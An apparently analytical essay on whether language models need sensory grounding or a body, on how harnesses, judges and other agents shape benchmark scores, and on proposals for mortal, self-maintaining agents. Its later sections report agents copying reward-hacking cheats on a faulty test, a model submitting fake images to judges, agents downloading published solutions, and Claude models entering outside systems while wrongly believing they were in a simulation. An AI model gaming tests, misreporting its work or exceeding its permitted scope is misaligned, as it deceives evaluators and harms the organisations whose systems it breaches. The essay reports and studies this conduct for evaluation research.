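Otto can use the address in his notebook to find the museum only because he already knows what streets and museums are. A language model trained only on text has never seen either. It learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of writing, so whatever it knows about streets comes from other words.

### The symbol grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who read them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner could look up words forever without learning what any of them refers to.

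Harnad's solution was to connect a few basic symbols to things through the senses. Most words could then get their meaning from other words. For example, a system that could pick out horses and stripes by sight could learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognize the first zebra it saw.

A text-only model has no such starting point, which suggests it should be worst at whatever people learn by sensing and moving. Researchers can test this prediction by comparing models' answers with people's. Harnad's original claim is harder to test, because a model might answer every question about zebras correctly and still, in his view, mean nothing by "zebra." In *Language writ large*, a later article built around a dialogue with ChatGPT, he accepts that its output is often indistinguishable from a person's but maintains that it has no grounding in the senses and movement.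 He suggests that constraints inherent in human language at a large scale may explain some of its success. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* takes a more empirical approach, arguing that if grounded and ungrounded systems represent concepts in measurably the same way, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters to the question under study.

### Rating the smell of a flower

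*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested the prediction on about 4,400 English words that thousands of people had already rated. Seven ratings, such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is, did not refer to a particular sense or part of the body. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much they experience it using their torso.

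Four models from 2023 received almost the same instructions as the people. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. At first, the model replied to some questions that it had no body, so the researchers reworded them to ask what "human beings" experience.

They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another. For the seven ratings that named no sense or body part, they found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons (seven ratings for each of four models). This fell to 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those results were GPT-4's. The test is fairly lenient because people often disagree, and a model that gives typical answers can agree with each person more than they agree with one another. A shortfall is therefore more informative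 than the lack of one.

In an earlier version of the work, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each rated words for pleasantness, and both models' ratings had a correlation above 0.90 with people's average ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the model and the people put the words in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. For how much people experience something with their feet and legs, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

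Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend on having moved. More text would help in the first case but probably not in the second.

Training on images seemed to help with ratings related to vision. On ratings of how much people experience something by sight, GPT-3.5 scored 0.27 and GPT-4 scored 0.76. GPT-4 also improved on touch, which suggests that learning from pictures can help with another sense. Across all 18 ratings, how strongly a rating was related to vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But the companies disclosed little about how these models differed, so differences other than image training may have contributed to the improvements.

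### Newer models

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) ran a similar test on 21 newer models, using 751 nouns and 14 ratings. The table gives some of the correlations with people's ratings. "Senses" is the average of five ratings, including color and touch, and "movement" is a single rating.

| Model | Senses | Movement | Social life | All 14 ratings |
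|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 3-VL 8B | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.52 |

Even a perfect model couldn't score 1, because people's ratings are not perfectly consistent. Chlapanis and colleagues give two estimates of the highest overall score to expect, 0.89 and 0.78. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has almost reached the lower estimate.

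The two Qwen models are about the same size, but only the "VL" model learned from images, and it did far worse on the senses. The text-only model's result shows that a model can predict people's sensory ratings well from text alone. The gap doesn't show that images do harm, because the two models may differ in other ways. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, compared 30 models on more than 1,700 questions about the senses and found that those trained on images did no better than text-only ones. Larger models often did much better than smaller ones. In Chlapanis and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 scored −0.16 on the senses with 8 billion parameters and 0.73 with 70 billion.

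Movement was still a weak point, but the lack of a body can't fully explain it. None of the 21 models has a body, yet their scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.69, and a fairly small model, Gemma 3 12B, scored highest. The questions were also in the first person ("I relate this word to ..."), so some models may have given answers about themselves rather than about people.

The models did much worse when they had to come up with the connections themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues asked for four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into sensation and movement, emotion and other inner states, social life, and verbal associations, then compared how often each noun drew each kind of answer from models and from people. The best model's correlation with people was about 0.37, whereas two groups of people should reach about 0.97. The models gave too many verbal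 associations and too few feelings. They mentioned sensation and movement about as often as people did, but for different nouns.

Translation may explain some of this gap, since people responded to German words and the models to English ones, but a second experiment with other words found a similar gap. Chlapanis and colleagues consider the problem specific to abstract concepts, but the best score for concrete words was only 0.53, while people should reach at least 0.92. A model can apparently know how people experience something without giving that experience the same importance that people do when describing it.

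Further training can narrow the gap in ratings without adding a body. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings. The correlation between which words the model and people treated as similar in how we sense and act on them rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch sensory ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words and even improved the results for movement. Training in a question-and-answer format improved the ratings much less, so the model may have learned partly how to do the rating task, as well as something about the senses.

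### Colors and sounds recovered from text

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT models how similar various sensations are. For colors, the models received the codes that web pages use, such as #FF0000 for red. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.89 with those of people who had seen the colors, and every model's correlation was above 0.6, including two trained only on text. On a map that puts similar colors close together, GPT-4's judgments formed the color wheel. The models also rated musical notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do.

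A color code contains the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could work out some of the similarity between two colors from the digits. The prompts also included three examples of people's judgments. The results for musical notes are harder to explain as memorized answers, because the human data were too new to be in the models' training text. GPT-4's advantage over the other models was about as large for pitch and taste as for colors, which counts against the idea that it improved because it had learned from images.

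Color words avoid the problem with codes. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) describes earlier work in which text-only models captured aspects of CIELAB, a color space designed so that distances match how different colors look. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that models organized colors in partly the same way across languages, but that this organization resembled CIELAB only weakly. The resemblance was greatest in the models' middle layers and disappeared by the output. The models may have learned more about how people talk about colors than about how colors look.

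Describing a scene can bring out more of a language model's sensory knowledge. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) compared text-only Qwen 3 models, which they gave picture captions, with a model trained only on images, which they gave the pictures. For each caption, they listed the other captions that the language model represented most similarly. They made the same kind of list for each picture in the image model and measured how much the lists overlapped. The overlap grew when they told the language model to imagine seeing the scene and let it write a description.

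For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya," a fried rice dish, the nearest captions included one about a lizard from Sri Lanka when the model was not told to imagine seeing the dish, apparently because it had written about geography. When it was told to, they included pancakes and spaghetti. Removing the sensory words from the descriptions reduced the overlap, but adding random visual words to captions reduced it too, so the details had to fit the scene. The instruction had a small practical benefit, raising a model's score from 64.8% to 67.1% on questions about pictures that it had to answer from captions.

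### Experience inherited from writers

Most people who wrote about colors had seen them. A defender of embodied cognition can therefore argue that language models still depend on bodies, because they draw on the bodily experience of the people who wrote their training text. Wu and colleagues' training data are an especially clear example, since each rating was a person's report of what people sense or do.

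Language models get their knowledge from people with bodies, so they could not exist if nobody had ever had one. It doesn't follow that a model needs a body of its own. Someone who has never left the tropics can learn from an explorer's diary what frostbite does to fingers. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) note in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the work by Xu and colleagues, that people learn many concepts from language alone. Even people born blind represent colors much as sighted people do. But their other senses give them something to connect new words to, which Harnad would say a text-only model lacks.

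Writers also leave out a great deal. For example, few people could describe exactly how hard to grip an egg. Learning from text alone takes a lot of text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training data.

In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at Go by playing against itself, without records of human games. People supplied the rules, but rules about placing stones contain little bodily experience. AlphaGo Zero's success shows that a system can learn a difficult skill without a body or its makers' experience of the task, at least in a small world with exact rules.

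### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree with Harnad that symbols need grounding but deny that this takes a body. For them, grounding connects symbols consistently and causally to something outside the symbols, which could be a website or a file. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, so a simulated body doesn't count. They then argue that an agent is intelligent if it has four properties:

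- Motivation: it prefers some states of its environment to others. This needs grounding, because symbols alone don't make one state better than another.
- Prediction: it can tell what is likely to come next. This doesn't need grounding, as language models show.
- Understanding of causes: it knows what its actions change. It has to act and observe the results, but it can do so in a digital environment.
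- Learning from experience: it uses past results to do better. It needs outside feedback about which results are good, but programs already learn this way in games.

None of the four requires a body, so Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence doesn't either. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* had already separated the two ideas. It explains that concepts can also get their meaning from a situation or from regularities in the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity.

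Much of the conclusion depends on the list of properties, which Ma and Narayanan chose by examining five established definitions of intelligence. They leave out physical intuition, such as a feel for how to grasp an object. But one of the five definitions is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and anyone who includes kitchens and forests in that range will count physical skill as part of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan reply that intelligence means mastery of the agent's own environment, so an agent that lives on the internet doesn't need physical skill. That reply drops the definition's requirement of a wide range of environments.

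The paper's main example is a language-model agent that has to earn a certain amount of money online. It might sell code fixes or small programs, track which work pays best and do more of it. A cooperative human sets the goal, transfers money, completes identity checks and gets the agent past tests meant to keep out bots. According to a footnote, energy and computing are essentially free.

The human contributes no ideas about how to reach the goal, so the example illustrates how planning could happen without a body. But the agent uses a human body whenever it needs one, and it gets its motivation, the first of the four properties, from the human. Because its energy is free, it never has to decide whether another hour of reasoning is worthwhile. Ma and Narayanan assume that a well-built agent like this would succeed, so the example explains their position but isn't evidence for it.

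"Can Cognition Be Separated from Its Environment?" leaves open whether text alone can ground meaning. Its argument therefore doesn't settle whether a language model that only reads and writes text is intelligent, though it clearly makes a stronger case for one that can use tools and see the results.

### Having a body or controlling what one observes

In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue that the most distinctive human achievements, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories, require a body as well as language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness. They think chatbots are limited mainly by having no body and, apparently, no awareness.

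A middle position is that an agent needs control over what it observes, and that a body is only one way to get it. A system can't tell from records of barometers falling before storms whether the falling needle causes the storm, but an agent that can push the needle down and watch the sky can find out. A program that can change a line of code and run it again has the same kind of control. This position fits Held and Hein's finding that kittens had to do the walking themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight.

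Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, argue that such control only makes learning more efficient, and that a program could work out the same causes without acting if it had enough of the right observations. This is plausible when the observations include other people's experiments, and text describes many of these. A model can read that pushing a barometer's needle doesn't change the weather. But if nobody has done the relevant experiment, the records may fit several explanations equally well, and someone has to act to choose between them.

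Beaulieu and Kriegman want to reserve the word "embodied" for systems that help build and maintain a body that could fail. By that standard, a program that can't move might be more embodied than a walking robot.

### Mathematics and movement

Mathematics is the clearest evidence against the view that advanced thought requires a body. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The result implies the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, though the models had never physically turned one. Cortex surgically disconnected from the body seems to fall asleep, but a computer doesn't need a brainstem to keep running.

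This proof required complex inference and presumably invention, even if, as Pothos and Widdows could say, it is not a symphony or a new scientific theory. The models produced it without the body that Pothos and Widdows consider just as essential to the highest achievements.

The cognitive scientists George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in 2000 that people build mathematical ideas out of bodily experience, for example by thinking of a set as a container. The proof shows that a system can extend mathematics without having those experiences itself. It doesn't show that Lakoff and Núñez are wrong about the origins of mathematics, because the models learned from mathematics that people had developed.

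Mathematics fits Ma and Narayanan's position well. The models found the proof, and a day later there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof checker can give a system consistent feedback from outside without contact with the physical world.

Physical skills are hard to learn from text because they depend on weights, friction and delays that text rarely records in enough detail. The controllers that made recent humanoid robots run learned by trial and error with simulated bodies. Text and pictures can still help a robot. In 2023 Google DeepMind built RT-2 by taking a model trained on web data and training it on recorded robot movements as well, so that it could control a robot arm. RT-2 succeeded in 62% of tests in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. It had learned about objects from the web, but it needed the recordings to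 learn how its commands would move the arm.

A system may be able to reason about the physical world without moving through it. Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that language models struggled with spatial questions. Newer models may do better, and scores also depend on the software around a model. Ma and Narayanan cite programs that learned about physical regularities such as gravity just by watching, but concede that this is extremely inefficient and that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition.

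## Testing an AI system together with its surroundings

Language models' scores on spatial questions depend partly on the software around them. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a similar problem in the 1940s. He complained that experimenters chose their subjects carefully but took very little care in choosing the situations they tested them in. A researcher who gives 100 people the same task in the same bare room learns how people vary, but her results may hold only for that task and that room. Brunswik's remedy, *representative design*, is to sample situations as carefully as subjects, drawing them from the circumstances to which the conclusions will apply.

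In a 1944 study, a student went about her ordinary life while an experimenter stopped her at irregular moments and asked her to judge the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates closely followed the objects' real sizes, even though a distant house can form a smaller image in the eye than a nearby cup. The study had one subject and many situations, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

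Brunswik also coined the term "ecological validity" to mean how well a cue predicts something in the world, as a banana's color predicts its ripeness. Most people now use it to mean how well laboratory results apply to everyday life.

### What a score measures

A language model on its own only produces text. To fix a bug or book a flight, it needs a *harness* (some researchers call it a scaffold), the software that gives a model tools, memory, instructions and a spending limit. The harness selects what input the model receives at each step and carries out the commands it writes. If a leaderboard lists a model at 60%, that score measures how the model performed with a particular harness, tools and budget on one sample of tasks.

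Here is an invented example, in which two models attempt the same tasks in two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B | 50 | 55 | 52.5 |
| Average | 55 | 47.5 | 51.25 |

A scores 10 points higher than B in harness 1 but 15 points lower in harness 2, so two people who each used a different harness would disagree about which model is better without either having made a mistake. A's average is 1.25 points below the overall average, and harness 1's is 3.75 points above it. If these effects added up, A would score 53.75 in harness 1. It scores 60, and the other 6.25 points come from how well this model and this harness suit each other, which statisticians call an interaction. In this example, the interaction accounts for 71% of the variance in the four scores, the harness for 26% and the model for 3%.

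### Changing the harness and keeping the model

Real harnesses can have large effects on performance. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine sets of tasks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. On web browsing, Claude models did better in the BrowserUse harness, while OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct. On a small set of programming tasks, a harness built for programming beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons.

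Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite a later result from the same leaderboard, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of those programming tasks in the specialized harness and 34% in the general one. They argue that for long tasks, the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models. On another programming benchmark, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in the same harness, while changing the harness raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 9.5 points. But this comparison favors their thesis because leading models are by definition close together, and including a weak model would have widened the 4.9-point range.

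In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in each of seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. They scored each task out of 100, with partial credit. The table gives the average scores for five of the models in three of the harnesses.

| Model | Claude Code | OpenCode | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.6 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 66.3 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
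| Kimi-K3 | 60.0 | 69.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 61.7 | 65.1 | 25.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.0 | 59.3 | 52.7 |

Qwen scores 5.8 points higher than Gemma in OpenCode but 26.8 points lower in Goose, so the reversal in the invented example does happen. Across all seven harnesses, Qwen's best and worst scores were 39.2 points apart, while the gap for each of the other nine models was between 5.0 and 9.5 points. Models with higher averages also tended to vary less.

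### Would a rerun have changed the score as much?

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so two runs of the same agent rarely produce the same score. *Harness-Bench* ran each combination only once, a weakness shared by most comparisons of harnesses. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) illustrates the problem with 15 customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved four fewer tasks after a change to one harness setting, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved two more on a repeat run with nothing changed.

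In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared the effect of changing the harness with that of rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in three coding harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness typically altered the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same one. On a larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were under 5 points, even allowing for chance. Averaged over those four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends the model long instructions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends very little.

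One exception was Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses on the larger set, apparently because its responses often reached the output limit and OpenCode did not let it continue. Another was DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks. Costs could differ even when scores were similar. For one model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

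Liu and Han probably found smaller effects than the 2025 leaderboard because they compared three mature products for programming, whereas the leaderboard compared specialized harnesses with a general one. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also found that the model mattered more than the harness. Across many benchmarks, the estimated effects of models covered a range 5.2 times as wide as those of harnesses. However, its statistical model added the two effects together, so it could not detect interactions like the one in the invented example. Model rankings often hold when the harness changes, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) suggests this is because it is hard to build a harness that lifts a weak model above a much stronger one on difficult tasks.

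The explanatory claim therefore holds more strongly in some cases than in others. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks in every run and every harness, so knowing the model is enough to predict its score quite well. But knowing only that the model is Qwen3.8-27B isn't enough to predict whether it will score 65 or 26 on Yao and colleagues' tasks.

### Why more tasks don't solve the problem

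Researchers who want a more reliable ranking usually add tasks. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, worked out when this helps. Leaving out differences between benchmarks, the reliability of a ranking of models is

*R* = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₘₜ/*t* + *V*ₘₕ/*h* + *V*ᵣ/(*th*))

*t* is the number of tasks and *h* is the number of harnesses. *V*ₘ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, *V*ₘₜ is the variance due to different models suiting different tasks, *V*ₘₕ is the variance due to different models suiting different harnesses, and *V*ᵣ is the remaining variance. Reliability runs from 0 to 1.

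Adding tasks shrinks the two terms divided by *t* but leaves *V*ₘₕ/*h* unchanged. If *V*ₘₕ is as large as *V*ₘ, reliability with one harness cannot exceed 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, no matter how many tasks are added. With four harnesses, the limit rises to 1/(1 + ¼), or 0.8.

Hardy and colleagues applied their method to 22 benchmarks. Rankings of particular combinations of model and harness were very reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99. The reliability of rankings of the models themselves ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have added at most about 0.10. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, much as Brunswik would have expected. The estimates are rough, since many of the benchmarks had results from only two or three harnesses. A company choosing a finished product can rely on the rankings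 of combinations, because it will use that model in that harness.

### Developers in their own code

Real work differs from a benchmark in more than the harness. By early 2025, the best models could fix more than half the problems in SWE-bench Verified. That year METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether such models helped experienced developers with their own projects. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do in open-source software they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI use for each task. One of the developers, who wrote about the study on domenic.me, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript.

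Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a benchmark, code only has to pass the tests, whereas these developers also had to check whether it fitted a large project with its own standards. They also knew the project well enough to work quickly without AI. The result applies to developers and projects like these, with the AI tools of early 2025.

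METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others. This time the original developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers the estimates unreliable and thinks the real speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One reported avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and some participants worked on other things while an agent ran, which made their hours hard to count.

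In Brunswik's terms, METR no longer had a representative sample of situations, because the spread of AI had changed which tasks developers were willing to submit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, fits this explanation. It estimated a speedup of 6% overall but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks were mostly of that kind, the average speedup on the remaining tasks would understate the speedup across all tasks.

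### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index measures whether AI can deliver complete pieces of paid work. Its 240 real freelance projects include architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, and took professionals a median of 11.5 hours each. Human judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort.

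Much of that increase surely comes from better models, but the surroundings improved too. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, scored 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026, in Chinese) describes the new harness, in which a second agent played a demanding client. This second agent opened the files, checked them against the instructions and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the money ran out. For each project, agents had up to 24 hours, a powerful graphics processor and, according to The Decoder, a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs.

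Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50, because its tokens cost more. The runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%, but we can't tell from these scores alone how much of Fable 5's lead came from its larger budget. Researchers would have to run old and new models in the same harness with the same limits to find out, though a client who only wants a finished animation doesn't need to know.

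Test results also depend on the judge. When the Center for AI Safety tried AI judges in place of people, the AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overstated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model itself.

### Cheating spreads among agents

The setting also affects whether an agent follows rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat, against the instructions, by writing code just to pass it.

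Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Others worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions. Of these, 4% cheated when the record showed only honest work, and 94% cheated when it showed a cheat that the system had accepted. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same in every case.

One explanation is that agents treated acceptance as permission. When Vaid added a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents working alone had no teammate's example to copy, but 30 of 68 still cheated after reading that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 given an empty record and no such sentence. The other explanation is that agents learned from the record how to pass the faulty test. This probably matters too, because most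 agents copied the cheat even when the record labeled it rejected.

When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it was hardly more likely to cheat on a new problem than an agent whose predecessor had seen no cheating. The experiments were limited to programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid had planted the first cheat. Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell whether agents were influenced by others or were already inclined to cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents that picked up exploits from a shared message board, and notes that they would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid avoided this problem in many of the experiments by controlling what each agent saw.

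A harness can affect a model's conduct even when the model has no teammates. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on 156 cases involving rules of conduct for banks. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when the harness included a reviewer, but 82.1% when it had to search for the rules. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did about equally well in all five harnesses. The difference between models in sensitivity to the harness fell just short of statistical significance.

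### When a model misjudges the test

An agent's behavior may also depend on how it interprets its situation. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases where Claude models got into outside organizations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

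The models tended to dismiss or misread considerable evidence that their surroundings were real. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. A model that has encountered many realistic simulations might have reason to discount such evidence, because a realistic detail that appears just as often in simulations has little ecological validity, in Brunswik's sense. But other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the history of the task were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as biased toward carrying on, and has withdrawn its earlier account, which relied heavily on what the models said they believed.

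Anthropic then built a simulated version of the case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so it is unclear what they would do in a real environment, which a safe replica cannot include.

Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the incidents. None of them had included a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted scope. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a system behaves in use is an open research problem.

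### Can controlled tests isolate stable traits?

A defender of ordinary testing can reply that a good test removes the surroundings on purpose. Physicists study falling objects in a vacuum because air resistance hides the regularity they are looking for. Similarly, a researcher might want to know what a model is like apart from the harness or team it happens to be in.

Some traits seem stable. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Controlled experiments are the best way to find out why behavior changes. Vaid could measure the effect of a label because everything else stayed the same, whereas in a representative sample of real teams, many other things would have varied along with the labels.

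But finding out that Opus 5.5's honesty was stable required testing it in different situations. That honesty might not hold in every situation, or for related models. Vaid cites another experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A controlled test can show that an accepted cheat causes copying, but measuring how often agents encounter one requires a sample of the teams that companies actually use.

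In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) see no way to measure general intelligence on one scale without making arbitrary choices, because it covers many goals in many environments. People, for example, would fail nearly every task on the deep-sea floor. On this view, a high score on one kind of test doesn't justify claims about very different tasks, and an error that few people would make doesn't prove a lack of intelligence. Arbitrary choices are less of a problem for narrower traits, such as skill at fixing software, because researchers can say roughly which situations count.

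### What a test report should state

Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers who compare models either use one harness for all of them or vary the harness systematically, and that they describe it in both cases. The evidence supports a somewhat longer list:

- The exact model, how much reasoning it could do, and whether another model ever stepped in. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 handed over to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in one index, and testers had to decide whether those answers should count.
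- The version of the harness, its instructions and tools, and how the testers connected it to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one.
- What the agent could reach. In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution, so they discarded those runs and cut off the web.
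- The limits on time, steps, tokens and money, and what the agent actually spent.
- Where the tasks came from, how the testers chose them, and which tasks or participants dropped out.
- How much scores varied when nothing changed. With 45 tasks, Liu and Han could expect to detect a difference of a dozen points only about half the time.
- Who or what judged the work, and whether the judge opened the files.
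- Which other agents were present, and what the agent could see of their work and its reception.
- What the testers told the agent about its situation, and whether it was true.

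## Building agents that must maintain themselves

An AI model that fails a test starts the next one in the same condition. People pay for its electricity, repair its servers and restore its files. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) that this protection holds AI back. They propose building agents that can wear out and die, which they expect to cope better with new situations and to care about others.

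### Making failure final

In this proposal the agent is part of its environment, like Emmy in the work on embedded agency, so events can change its sensors, its motors and even its rule for choosing actions. Some of these changes damage the agent. For example, a designer could blank out part of what it sees, weaken its motors as they wear, or let heat from its own computing slow it down. All of this can be simulated, so a simulated body counts as embodiment here.

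Failure must also be permanent. Agents usually learn by trial and error over many episodes. A simulated robot that falls over returns to its starting position undamaged and keeps what it learned from the fall. Christov-Moore and colleagues call an agent mortal only if it can reach a state where its actions no longer make any difference and nobody resets it.

An agent that can die is harder to train, because it can't learn from its own death. Animals inherit much of their caution from ancestors that survived. A mortal robot would need a similar inheritance, or would need to learn from near misses and from what happened to other robots.

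### Counting the futures an agent can reach

Christov-Moore and colleagues think the best way to survive for a long time is to keep many options open. They measure these options by *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about its future states:

empowerment = max *I*(*A*;*S*′)

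*A* is what the agent does over a chosen period, *S*′ is the state that results, and *I* is mutual information. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If outcomes don't depend on chance, empowerment is log₂ of the number of distinct outcomes the agent can bring about. With eight outcomes it is 3 bits, and if a broken motor leaves only two, it falls to 1 bit. In a terminal state every action leads to the same result, so empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0.

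Unreliable actions also reduce empowerment. Suppose a robot has two buttons, one for each of two rooms, and each button takes it to the intended room 75% of the time and to the other room otherwise. The robot can still reach both rooms, but its empowerment is only 0.19 bits because its choice of button weakly predicts where it will end up.

Empowerment also depends on the period over which it is measured. A robot in an open field with a nearly empty battery has many options for the next minute but none an hour from now. Unlike viability, which measures how well a system keeps itself in existence, empowerment measures control, regardless of whether the outcomes are good. A player who can choose among eight ways to lose a chess game still has 3 bits of empowerment.

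### From survival to care

The argument from mortality to care has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

1. A mortal agent has to maintain itself. This follows almost directly from the setup, since an agent that doesn't will soon stop.
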